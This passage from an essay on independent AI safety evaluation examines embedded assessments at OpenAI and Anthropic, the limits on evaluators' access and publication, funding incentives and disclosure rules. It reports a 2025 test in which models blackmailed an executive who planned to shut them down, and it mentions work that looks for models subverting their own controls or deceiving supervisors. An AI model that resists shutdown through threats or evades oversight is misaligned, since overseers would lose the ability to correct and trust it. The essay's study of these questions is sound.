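METR started work at Anthropic on August 12, a month before Altman's pledge. The terms of that work appear in METR's report and in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). On November 16, OpenAI named its first four embedded assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: METR, Apollo Research, the nonprofit Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. The table compares three of the arrangements. Tokens are the units of text by which AI companies bill usage, and checkpoints are versions of a model saved during training.

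| Arrangement | Length | Access | Payment and computing | Control over publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | 11 weeks | About 15 staff interviews; data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use | No payment; free tokens | Anthropic could redact anything non-public; METR could disclose that it had |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | 4 months | Selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring records; pre-approved staff | OpenAI supplies tools and computing power | OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
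| Transluce at OpenAI | 6 weeks | A handful of models, at least one of them internal; selected alignment tests and past transcripts | No payment; OpenAI covers computing costs | OpenAI may request redactions; no published results on internal-only models |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of any agreement. OpenAI approves the individual assessors and can screen them for conflicts of interest. Transluce can request more access during the six-week pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish its requests and OpenAI's refusals. It can take disputes to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will also receive the unredacted report.

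The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is the most damaging term. A major reason for going inside a company is to inspect models that the public can't test. If Transluce found that an internal model deceived its supervisors while the released ones did not, the committee would learn of it, but the public report could cover only the released models.

Transluce and OpenAI also plan a more thorough assessment in early 2027, on terms they have yet to settle. That assessment should produce better evidence, but the prospect of it gives Transluce a reason to keep OpenAI happy during the pilot.

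Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a larger project, in which six people look for signs that models try to subvert their own controls or those of their successors. Apollo considers its right to publicly explain the limits of its work essential. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes another condition, that Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer mentioned that a monitoring system had stopped working for a weekend, Apollo would have to find the gap in the records or ask OpenAI to confirm it formally. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how it limited the conclusions, but it couldn't publish what the engineer had said.

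METR's first assignment at OpenAI is to look for misbehaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. METR sets its own priorities within the agreed access. Goodfire, by contrast, produces findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will also publish some of them. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal is some evidence of independence, but OpenAI might still want to buy Goodfire, which gives Goodfire a financial reason to keep OpenAI's good opinion.

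### Whether OpenAI has kept its pledge

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors had very narrow access, that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees, and that nobody could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Employees who remember that Tomek Korbak attributed his dismissal to his communications with METR may be reluctant to make contact.

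OpenAI's Lama Ahmad replied that the company was sharing some of its most sensitive tools and models. A spokesperson told NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations, that assessors may ask to speak to other employees, and that OpenAI expects to deepen the relationships over time. These are reasonable points about a pilot, but it still doesn't match Altman's promise. Transluce, which accepted the terms and has no obvious reason to play them down, says its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. Mowshowitz thinks the programme plausibly meets OpenAI's separate commitments under the White House Accord.

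A sharper dispute began in early December. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said that OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training". *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called this a mischaracterisation of the initial access and said he was disappointed by an attempt to influence decisions during the discussions. Nightingale argued in a memo that OpenAI was offering less access than it had announced in November, and too little to assess the claims Apollo was meant to check. *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Apollo had already said the pilot's terms fell short of its own standard for a credible embedded evaluation.

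Chen's reference to "initial" access is consistent with the November announcement, which divided Apollo's work into two stages. But for the first stage alone, OpenAI had promised access to selected public and unreleased models, as well as monitoring systems and flagged behaviour. If Meinke's description is accurate, OpenAI is offering less than that. Outsiders can't settle this without seeing the agreement and OpenAI's later instructions.

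The quarrel is also evidence about soft capture. Apollo criticised OpenAI publicly while negotiating for access, which a thoroughly captured evaluator would not have done. Chen's reply shows other evaluators that such criticism can strain the relationship. The access Apollo eventually gets, and whether OpenAI invites it back, will show how much the criticism hurt Apollo.

### What METR could tell the public about Anthropic

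METR's work at Anthropic is the best case for judging these arrangements because it has already produced a report. METR wanted to know how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. This matters because AI systems that improve their successors could make progress too fast for people to control. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on the project until October 29.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. The main measurement came from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores had grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Including every developer's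 models in the analysis reduced the estimate to 1.4. METR also guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the acceleration, but described this figure as substantially uncertain.

METR says in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated aim was to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a serious reason, because describing which uses of AI had sped up research would help competitors copy them, and speeding up the whole industry would defeat the purpose of a safety report.

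The same redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial secrets, and outsiders cannot tell which motive led to a particular redaction. It is also unclear whether Anthropic would have benefited from hiding a high estimate. The report appeared two weeks before Anthropic's shares began trading, when evidence of rapid progress might have pleased investors but worried regulators.

Readers can still use public benchmark scores to check whether Anthropic's released models keep improving at the faster pace. METR also published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss, which shows roughly where the gaps are. Readers can't check the interviews or the estimate that AI caused 80 percent of the speed-up. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to rely on METR's judgement where another expert might have disagreed.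 Even so, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the report had led many people to expect faster progress.

Access also let METR compare Anthropic's public and private statements. Anthropic's public report in August acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the overall speedup could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

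Anthropic's public statement was defensible but left out an important doubt. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in July was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic's right to redact therefore did not stop METR from contradicting the company on an important point.

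### University researchers

Few academics work inside an AI company as embedded evaluators. Most test released models through the same paid service as any other customer, and their main practical problem is cost. Short chats are cheap, but an agent may use many tokens on one task. A study that gave five models 100 tasks each and ran every task 20 times would need 10,000 runs, which would cost $30,000 at $3 a run. Free credits from a developer would solve the problem, but researchers would then depend on the developer to renew them. This dependence is not limited to universities, since METR also uses access and tokens from AI companies for its research and engineering.

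Researchers can avoid this dependence by studying models with downloadable weights, which they can run on their own machines and keep. But the results may not hold for the closed models that most people use, and if researchers study whichever models are easiest to obtain, access still determines what the field works on.

Researchers who test models also face legal risks. Terms of service commonly forbid customers to bypass a model's safeguards, but researchers have to try this to test whether the safeguards work. The company could close a researcher's account or, in principle, sue for breach of contract. Researchers might also worry about American laws on computer hacking. Lawsuits against good-faith researchers are rare, but even a small chance of one may lead a doctoral student to drop a project.

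In March 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a safe harbour for this kind of research. Companies would promise not to take legal action against people who tested their models in good faith and reported problems responsibly, and not to suspend their accounts. Companies could let universities or other independent bodies decide who qualified. The promise about accounts matters because researchers with legal protection still can't do the research without an account. Hundreds of researchers and other supporters signed an open letter endorsing the idea.

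Companies have since opened some kinds of testing to outsiders, mostly by offering rewards. In August 2024 Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for methods that reliably defeated its safeguards across many dangerous subjects. In 2025 OpenAI offered $25,000 for a similar attack on its protections against biological misuse, but it chose the participants from applicants and required them to sign confidentiality agreements. These schemes give researchers permission and money to test what the company wants tested. The 2024 proposal would also have protected research the company had not requested and might dislike.

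In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) analyse such dependence more broadly by separating design authority (control over what evaluators test and how) from infrastructure authority (control over the computing power, data, money and model access a test needs). They also ask on what terms others provide these resources and whether the resources are good enough for the purpose. They consider an evaluator independent if it can choose its targets, publish freely, continue its work when new models appear, and run adversarial tests without risking its access.

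Adan and colleagues applied this framework to 12 African evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025 and to three joint exercises by government AI safety institutes. Kenya's institute, for example, designed new tasks on fraud and impersonation for one exercise and translated test data into Kiswahili, but there is no record that it ran any of the models. None of the African projects that had design authority but lacked infrastructure authority was more than partially independent. This follows partly from the definition, since a project that needs a provider's approval to continue can't count as fully independent. Twelve well-documented projects are also too few to show how common each arrangement is.

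The distinction is still useful outside Africa. METR largely designed its own assessment of Anthropic, but Anthropic controlled the data, so Adan and colleagues would class the assessment as "dependent innovation". In their scheme, free credits give an evaluator only partial control because the provider can withdraw them, while a philanthropic grant gives the evaluator control for the funded period. This suggests a university grant to buy model usage at the ordinary price would protect a researcher better than credits of the same value from the developer.

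### When to accept restricted access

Refusing such terms can also leave the public less informed. If METR had turned down Anthropic's conditions, the public would still have had the company's statement that the speed-up was below two, but no outsider's account of the doubts in the private version. A refusal might not have produced better terms either, because a company that doesn't need a particular evaluator can invite a less demanding one or nobody at all. Mowshowitz makes a similar point about OpenAI, which voluntarily admitted four credible groups.

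A shallow assessment, however, risks making a company look more closely examined than it is. OpenAI has resisted publicly led oversight and, according to Faisal, argues that outside assessors like Apollo can help the industry keep itself safe. An evaluator that accepts very limited access may strengthen that argument without learning much.

On balance, restricted access is worth accepting if the evaluator can publicly describe the restrictions, say how they affected its conclusions and announce that it is leaving if they become too severe. If the evaluator lacks those rights, readers could mistake a narrow test for a thorough one. Evaluators would have more bargaining power if they all insisted on the same minimum. They could start with AEF-1, a standard published by the AI Evaluator Forum on access, resources and freedom of analysis. Transluce will use it to document its conditions at OpenAI.

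Better contracts could remove much of the remaining dependence. A company should grant access for a fixed period and be able to end it early only for reasons listed in the contract, such as a security breach. Renewal should follow published criteria, so that an evaluator that isn't invited back doesn't have to guess whether its last report was the reason. If either side withdraws, it should have to say so.

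Redactions need similar limits. The contract could define the kinds of information the company may remove and require it to object within, say, 30 days, after which the evaluator could publish. An independent expert with no shares in the company could see the full text and settle disputes. The evaluator could publish results about an internal model when the company releases a model based on it, or after six months if it hasn't. An unredacted copy should also go to someone outside the company's ownership, such as a government institute. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is a useful check on management but would be a less suitable recipient, because it belongs to a foundation that owns about a quarter of OpenAI.

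Free computing power creates less dependence if the company commits the full amount at the start and can't reclaim it. The company's staff should be able to speak to evaluators without prior approval, under written rules about the few subjects they must avoid. Companies would lose some control, and a leak could do real harm, so they might reasonably insist on security checks and fines for breaches. A law requiring independent audits could impose such terms on every company, but a company that wants outsiders to believe its safety claims could offer these terms now.

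## Whether the incentives favour alarm or reassurance

Critics disagree about whether money and access bias evaluators toward alarm or reassurance. On September 14, 2026, the blogger Kevin Bass accused METR of belonging to a network that profits from fear of AI. Two days later, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR was too close to Anthropic to restrain it. Both pointed to METR's ties to Anthropic, so the ties alone can't show the direction of any bias.

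Disputes over these incentives usually involve one of three hypotheses: that company money makes safety research too reassuring, that nonprofit money makes it too alarming, or that AI companies profit from alarm. More than one could be true, since a company might want people to fear AI in general and still trust its own product.

### Company money and reassurance

The argument that incentives favour reassurance rests on the premise that a finding of danger costs a company sales, by frightening customers or delaying a release. It also requires that the company can reward or punish the people who might find the danger, and that those people respond by looking less hard, softening their conclusions or leaving results unpublished.

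Abdalla and Abdalla made a similar argument about professors, and Gyges applies it to evaluators. Gyges writes that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it gives METR. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges notes that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people she was auditing would generally have to recuse herself. That is a reasonable standard, but it doesn't show that friendship has changed any of METR's findings.

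### Nonprofit money and alarm

The opposite argument is that nonprofits have a reason to overstate the danger of AI if donors give more to AI safety when they believe the danger is greater, and if nonprofits can influence this belief. Even if nonprofit staff are entirely honest, donors may fund the most worried groups and let the others close.

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who became President Trump's adviser on AI, is the best-known proponent of this view. Fortune (2025) reports that he blamed public distrust of AI on a $1 billion plot by a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of effective altruist billionaires. He cited the researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who has documented hundreds of groups that favour strict regulation or a moratorium and traced much of their funding to a few donors.

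Bass gave the strongest version of the argument that incentives favour alarm in a September 2026 post. He argued that the donors who support METR also support the Tarbell Center, which funds journalism about AI, so the same people are "selling the problem, and then selling the solution". Anthropic's growth makes these donors richer, he said, they fund more warnings, and the warnings create demand for more evaluators. *Anthropic大瓜被扒出* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿, reported that the post drew nearly six million views within days and that Yann LeCun, an AI pioneer and longstanding critic of such warnings, shared it. A week after Bass's post, Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) described evaluators, donors and journalists as a "reinforcing system". The foundation campaigns against what it regards as online censorship, and much of its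 evidence concerns people who used to work on disinformation rather than the effect of money on research.

Donations to AI safety have risen along with concern about AI, but the technology also improved enormously over the same years, so donors may have been reacting to the models rather than to the nonprofits. Greed is also an unconvincing explanation for researchers' alarm, because most safety researchers could earn far more at an AI company. The argument from selection is stronger because it doesn't require anyone to be greedy.

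Some of the critics' figures are too large. The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* cites the Bull Moose Project, an advocacy group, for a count of $5.9 billion over six years, but that total includes left-of-centre political causes. By Manifund's count, donors gave AI safety about $570 million in 2025 and much less in earlier years.

### Alarm as advertising and as regulatory capture

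Companies might gain from alarm in two ways. Warning that a model is dangerously capable also advertises its abilities, which may attract customers and investors. Frightened legislators may also pass rules that a rich company can afford to follow but its smaller rivals can't. Economists call it regulatory capture when an industry shapes the rules meant to restrain it so that they serve its own interests.

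Bass makes this charge too, calling Anthropic and the groups around it a "regulatory capture machine". The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports a similar accusation, that the warnings promote regulation which will favour Anthropic. Anthropic answers that good governance requires more scrutiny of every AI company, including itself. Some critics on the left agree with Bass that the fears are industry hype.

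As a test of sincerity, Sacks told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down if they were worried, and to stop asking for anything in return (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). He thinks legal liability for harmful products should discipline the companies, without a system of government approval. A company that slowed down on its own would show that it meant its warnings, but one that refused might also mean them, because it could expect less careful rivals to take its place. Asking for a rule that binds everyone doesn't show whether a company is sincere, because a cynical company would ask for one too.

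Political spending gives some evidence of how AI companies expect regulation to affect them. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave $25 million to Leading the Future, a network that opposes most AI regulation. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports safeguards. If strict rules reliably protected the leading companies from competition, Brockman's donation would be hard to explain. The capture hypothesis therefore fits Anthropic better than OpenAI, although a company could still use alarm as advertising while its president was paying to fight regulation.

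Anthropic's stock market listing makes part of this testable. Researchers could collect the dates of surprising safety findings about the company's models, whether made by the company or by outsiders, and compare how its share price moved on those days with an index of technology shares. The shares would tend to rise relative to the index if investors treated danger as a sign of capability, and to fall if they expected lost sales. A few weeks of trading are not enough for this test, but a few years might be.

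### The backlash of September 2026

The accusations against safety groups multiplied after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on September 8 and announced it in a series of posts that drew more than 170 million views. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then wrote an essay calling for slower development and proposing METR as an example of an embedded evaluator. Sacks told CBS News that the concern was "becoming a panic", and President Trump called fears of AI taking over the world a hoax.

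In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, written for the newsletter Model Republic, Tyler Johnston (2026) tried to find out who was driving the criticism. He used keyword searches to collect more than 10,000 posts on X and identify dozens of accounts that promoted the attacks. He sorted the posts into nine themes, including attacks on METR and descriptions of effective altruism as a "doomer cult", and posts on every theme surged after Coxon's resignation. Johnston attributed much of the activity to an overlapping group of accounts with ties to the White House, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and political organisations including Leading the Future.

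Johnston conceded that many groups warning about AI are well funded and that any powerful interest group deserves scepticism, but he mainly asked people to examine the accusers in the same way. That request is fair, and his evidence shows that industry-linked accounts helped to spread the criticism, though not that they caused most of it. He chose accounts because they were already promoting the attacks, and several prominent ones had no known ties to the industry. The sudden surge could also have happened without coordination, since everyone was reacting to the same news. He made no matching count of posts by safety groups and their allies, so his claim that the accusation fits the accusers "just as much" is only an impression. Johnston also has an interest in the answer, because he founded the Midas Project, a nonprofit that campaigns for more accountability from AI companies.

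One paid campaign is better documented. Obsolete recounts that Build American AI, a group affiliated with Leading the Future, offered influencers money to warn about Chinese AI. The journalist Taylor Lorenz received one of the offers and exposed the scheme in WIRED. In this case an industry-linked group was paying for alarm, though about a competitor. Model Republic has also named OpenAI as the likely backer of Acutus, a website with an invented journalist that attacked safety advocates. PauseAI's *Investigation reveals AI is being used to smear safety advocates* repeats this account, but PauseAI campaigns for a halt to AI development and was one of the site's targets, and OpenAI's backing is far from proven.

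Both sides have money. Gage puts spending by AI-focused super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections, at $72.3 million by November 6. Safety and populist groups spent $44.4 million of that, and groups opposed to regulation spent $27.9 million. The safety groups have not always been open about their donors. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* pointed out that Anthropic was the only donor Public First Action had publicly disclosed. Transformer was criticising its own side, since it has received money from AI safety donors.

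### White hat bias

Research on obesity suggests that nonprofits should not be exempt from this kind of suspicion just because they seek no profit. In their 2010 article *White Hat Bias*, the obesity researchers Mark Cope and David Allison gave that name to distorting information to serve ends that people consider righteous.

Cope and Allison looked at how later papers described two trials that had tried to reduce children's weight by discouraging sugary drinks. One trial found a benefit on one measure of weight but not on another, and the other found a clear benefit only among the heaviest children. More than two-thirds of the papers that cited these trials exaggerated the evidence that cutting down on sugary drinks reduces weight. The scientists who exaggerated generally had nothing to sell. They probably thought that sugary drinks were bad for children and that a stronger claim would do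 no harm.

Cope and Allison declared funding from food and drink companies, among others, so they had an interest in showing that critics of the industry exaggerate. But anyone can check their main result by reading the trials and the papers that cite them. The sample covers only two trials and can't show that righteous bias is as strong as commercial bias.

The same thing could easily happen in AI safety. A campaigner might report that a model tried to blackmail an engineer, without mentioning that researchers had built the scenario to leave the model few other options. People at a company that considers itself unusually responsible could err in the other direction by assuming that their safeguards work. White hat bias comes from belief, so it isn't a conflict of interest in itself. But a nonprofit whose income also depends on the cause has both problems, and an outsider can seldom tell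 them apart.

### Findings that hurt the finder

If company money favours reassurance, tests controlled by a company should find fewer faults than independent tests of the same model. If nonprofit money favours alarm, nonprofits should overestimate danger more often than they underestimate it. If companies profit from alarm, they should publicise frightening results and exaggerate how fast AI is improving. If Bass's theory is right, METR should be alarming about AI in general but gentle with Anthropic.

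The result of METR's best-known experiment went against the hypothesis that incentives favour alarm. METR worries about AI speeding up AI research, so a finding that AI tools make programmers much faster would have supported its concern. In early 2025 it recruited 16 experienced developers, who chose 246 real tasks from their own open-source projects. METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. The developers expected AI to make them 24 percent faster, and afterwards they believed it had made them about 20 percent faster, but they took about 20 percent longer when they could use it.

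The later results are less reliable. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, explain that METR began a larger experiment in August 2025, but many developers declined to take part because they no longer wanted to work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, and it couldn't accurately time people who ran several AI agents at once. According to METR (2026), developers from the original group now finished tasks about 18 percent faster with AI (the confidence interval runs from 38 percent faster to 9 percent slower). New recruits were 4 percent faster (from 15 percent faster to 9 percent slower). METR thinks the true gains could be much higher, since the people who benefited most were the most likely to refuse to take part. That correction favours alarm, but METR had a good reason for making it. Chen and Stratton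 (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, also found productivity gains from AI coding tools across 718 firms, though the firms' output rose by less.

People in the safety field have also underestimated AI's effect on research more recently. In METR's 2026 survey of how much AI increased the value of people's work, its own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group. METR suspects this is because they remembered the 2025 trial, in which developers had overestimated their gains. Mowshowitz writes that METR's team did not expect the acceleration it found at Anthropic, and that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, while METR estimated about two. A nonprofit that inflated danger to raise money would be unlikely to err in this direction.

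METR's criticism of Anthropic's August risk report is harder to interpret. METR objected to the report's estimate that Anthropic's research had accelerated by a factor of "less than two". Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at roughly a doubling of the pace of progress (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*), so the estimate was convenient for a company that didn't want to declare the threshold crossed. In November, after METR's report, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

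This counts against the idea that soft capture had silenced METR, Bass's prediction that METR would protect Anthropic, and the idea that Anthropic exaggerates AI's progress at every opportunity, though it is what we would expect of METR if the alarm hypothesis were true. However, METR also agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, which an organisation that profited from fear had no need to concede. According to Brinsa, Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder in charge of its safety policy, also said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

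AI companies also report faults in their own models. In June 2025 Anthropic published a test of its own choosing in which AI models managed a fictional company's email, which revealed that an executive planned to shut them down. Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96 percent of trials, the same rate as Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and higher than the 80 percent for OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August also covers misalignment (behaviour its developers did not intend) that the company already knew about. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low". It also disclosed an eleven-month gap it had missed in its automated screening for chemical and biological misuse. Even so, it rated no category of risk higher than "low". As with sponsored drug trials, readers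 should judge the findings and the overall conclusion separately.

| Finding | Company money favours reassurance | Nonprofit money favours alarm | Companies profit from alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR found that AI tools slowed developers | Unclear, since it is calming about danger but bad for sales | Against | No clear prediction |
| METR found that Anthropic understated its acceleration | Fits Anthropic's behaviour but not METR's | Fits | Against |
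| Anthropic reported faults in its own models | Against | No clear prediction | Fits |

None of the hypotheses fits all three findings. The last row also shows why this debate rarely ends. Someone who distrusts an AI company can explain its reassuring papers as protecting sales and its alarming papers as advertising. Neither kind of paper supports this theory, because the theory explains both equally well.

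### The findings nobody sees

Published faults are weak evidence of an AI company's honesty, though its defenders often cite them as proof, because outsiders cannot count the faults it kept to itself. Suppose a company's researchers find 30 faults in a year. An open company publishes all of them. A secretive company that gives each fault only a 10 percent chance of publication still has a 96 percent chance of publishing at least one. If a reader initially thinks the company is equally likely to be open or secretive, learning that it published at least one fault should raise the reader's probability that it is open from 50 percent to only 51 percent.

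A secretive company might also publish its minor faults and hide the serious ones, which would make even a long list misleading. Nonprofits could also publish selectively. METR's slowdown result shows that METR will publish an unexciting finding about AI, but not how many such findings other groups have left unpublished.

A company that controls the publication of an outside review can suppress unfavourable findings. Before publishing Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR had to give Anthropic the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. Anthropic did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions. This reflects well on Anthropic, but if a company did veto a review, there would be no published record of it. Anthropic could also edit METR's summary of its unpaid tests on Claude Mythos 5.1,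 though METR approved the final version (METR, 2026). If evaluators announced every review before starting it, readers would at least notice when one failed to appear.

### A fairer test

A fair test would give people with different funders the same evidence, which the comparisons of company and university papers did not do. OpenAI and Anthropic came closer in 2025, when each company ran its own safety tests on the other's public models. Anthropic found OpenAI's o3 model at least as well behaved overall as its own models, which would be unlikely if Anthropic were simply biased towards its own products. But the companies used different tests, so differences between their findings could reflect the testers, the tests or both.

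Researchers could measure how a tie to a company affects risk ratings by asking company employees, nonprofit staff and academics to rate the danger shown in the same file of test results from 0 to 100. Each rater's copy would carry a randomly chosen company's name. Suppose Anthropic's employees gave the file an average of 40 under OpenAI's name and 32 under Anthropic's, while people with no tie to either company gave it 41 and 40. The employees' ratings fell by 8 points and the outsiders' by 1, so the estimated effect of the employees' tie is 7 points. If employees instead rated the file 7 points lower than outsiders did under both names, the cause might be their expertise or general optimism.

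Testing nonprofits requires a different comparison, because they supposedly benefit from finding danger in any company's models. As in the experiment on forensic experts, researchers could hire specialists at the same fee and randomly tell half that they were working for an AI company and the other half that they were working for a campaign group. If some of the models they assessed had known faults, the results would show which group was more accurate, as well as whether the groups disagreed. Researchers would need to publish every result from both experiments and tell participants afterwards about any deception.

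### What a motive can and can't refute

Even a proven bias would not make a person's argument wrong. Other people can check the reasons a person gives, and those reasons are good or bad regardless of who pays that person. If Bass is wrong about METR, the evidence will be in METR's accounts or record, not in his politics. Likewise, if METR is wrong about Anthropic, a critic should be able to point to the mistake.

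People often name a motive instead of answering the argument. When Transformer asked Nathan Leamer of Build American AI to comment for *The tech non-profit sending most of its money to the consultancy*, his statement opened with a list of the outlet's funders. Readers could reasonably want to know about those funders, since the funding might explain why Transformer investigated that organisation rather than another. But the list was not evidence of whether the nonprofit had sent its money to the consultancy.

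Motive matters more for testimony, where a reader has to take someone's word. Suppose a model has a 20 percent chance of being dangerous. A neutral expert gives the right answer 90 percent of the time. An expert who gains from alarm reports danger 95 percent of the time when it is real and 60 percent of the time when it isn't.

| Expert | Report | Probability of danger after the report |
|---|---|---|
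| Neutral | Dangerous | 69% |
| Neutral | Safe | 3% |
| Gains from alarm | Dangerous | 28% |
| Gains from alarm | Safe | 3% |

The second expert's warning deserves much less weight than the neutral expert's, but it still raises the probability of danger. Her reassurance is about as informative as the neutral expert's, because she so rarely offers it. For an expert who gains from reassurance, the pattern reverses, and her warnings deserve the most weight. The calculation depends on which way the expert leans and whether she reports whatever she finds, and in AI safety readers often know neither.

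METR's report on Anthropic draws on both public and redacted evidence. METR's funding and friendships hardly matter for the trend in public benchmark scores, because anyone can recalculate it. They matter much more for the report's estimate of how much of the acceleration came from AI, which rests partly on the redacted evidence.

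## Disclosure in research papers and what it achieves

Readers who can't check an expert's claims themselves need to know how the expert might be biased. Often their only guide is a short statement of funding and interests at the end of the paper. Journals and conferences decide what that statement must include, and some of the venues that publish the most AI safety research ask for very little.

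### What authors must declare

*Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* reports that *Science* asks authors to disclose conflicts of interest from the previous five years, *PNAS* from the previous four and *Nature* from the previous three. An academic whose OpenAI grant ended three and a half years ago would normally have to declare it to *Science* and *PNAS* but not to *Nature*.

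The three-year figure comes from the general policy of *Nature*'s publisher, Springer Nature. Its *Competing Interests* page starts the period three years before the work began, and includes older interests if readers could reasonably think they mattered. It covers grants, jobs (including expected ones) and shares, including those of a spouse or child. It sets no minimum sum, but suggests declaring anything that "could embarrass the author were it to become publicly known". PNAS's *Editorial & Journal Policies*, as they stood in 2020, required authors to enter their interests in the submission system and warned of sanctions for leaving any out.

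Among the main machine learning conferences, NeurIPS (2026) has the most detailed rule. The final version of an accepted paper must list outside support for the work, including donated computing, and any other financial relationship, however small, from the previous 36 months that readers might think influenced the work. ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* requires a declaration at submission and gives an example relevant to AI safety, a company paying for work that evaluates its own product. Reviewers don't normally see the declaration, because it could reveal who wrote the paper. ICLR only recommends an ethics statement, in which authors may mention conflicts and sponsorship.

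| Venue | Declaration of interests | Period covered |
|---|---|---|
| *Science* | Required | 5 years |
| *PNAS* | Required | 4 years |
| *Nature* | Required | 3 years |
| NeurIPS 2026 | Required in the final version | 36 months |
| ICML | Required at submission, with a summary in the final version | None stated |
| ICLR 2027 | Optional | None stated |
| arXiv | Not mentioned in the submission guidelines | None |

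The last row matters a great deal because AI researchers usually post their papers on the preprint server arXiv months before a conference accepts them, and some never submit them anywhere else. The server's *Submission Guidelines* cover file formats and figures but not competing interests. The server does expect authors to report significant use of AI writing tools, and ICLR requires a statement about AI use, so authors may have to explain how a chatbot helped with a paper without having to say who paid for the research.

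None of the conference rules clearly requires company researchers to disclose their equity. NeurIPS exempts an author's main employer if the paper lists it as the primary affiliation, so an Anthropic employee can write "Anthropic" under her name without mentioning equity. Readers will guess that she owns shares, but they can't tell whether the shares are worth $200,000 or $200 million. System cards fall outside these rules because companies publish them themselves. There seems to be no survey of how often company papers or system cards mention equity.

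### Whether authors comply

Until recently, machine learning researchers rarely declared conflicts of interest. Hagendorff and Meding (2020), in *Ethical Considerations and Statistical Analysis of Industry Involvement in Machine Learning Research*, searched 10,772 papers published between 2015 and 2019 at NeurIPS, ICML and the computer vision conference CVPR. Roughly 15 to 20 percent of the papers by purely academic teams named a company in their acknowledgements, but only three of all the papers searched contained an explicit conflict of interest statement. The search would have missed statements headed "competing interests", and the papers predate the current NeurIPS disclosure rule.

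The ACL, the main professional body for research on language processing, did not require a conflict-of-interest statement in early 2025. In *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, Bosten and Kleinberg (2025) examined 58,687 papers from its conferences and journals and found that 28 percent had at least one author from a company, rising to more than a third in 2024. They treat every such paper as having a conflict of interest. Readers can already see those company ties in the author list, but the count can't show how many of the other 72 percent had grants or consulting work that the papers didn't disclose.

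Adding a disclosure box to a form would help, although people can fill it in without thinking. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (2026) found statements about AI use in 64 percent of papers submitted to ICLR, but the statements in 95 submissions were identical.

### The social media study

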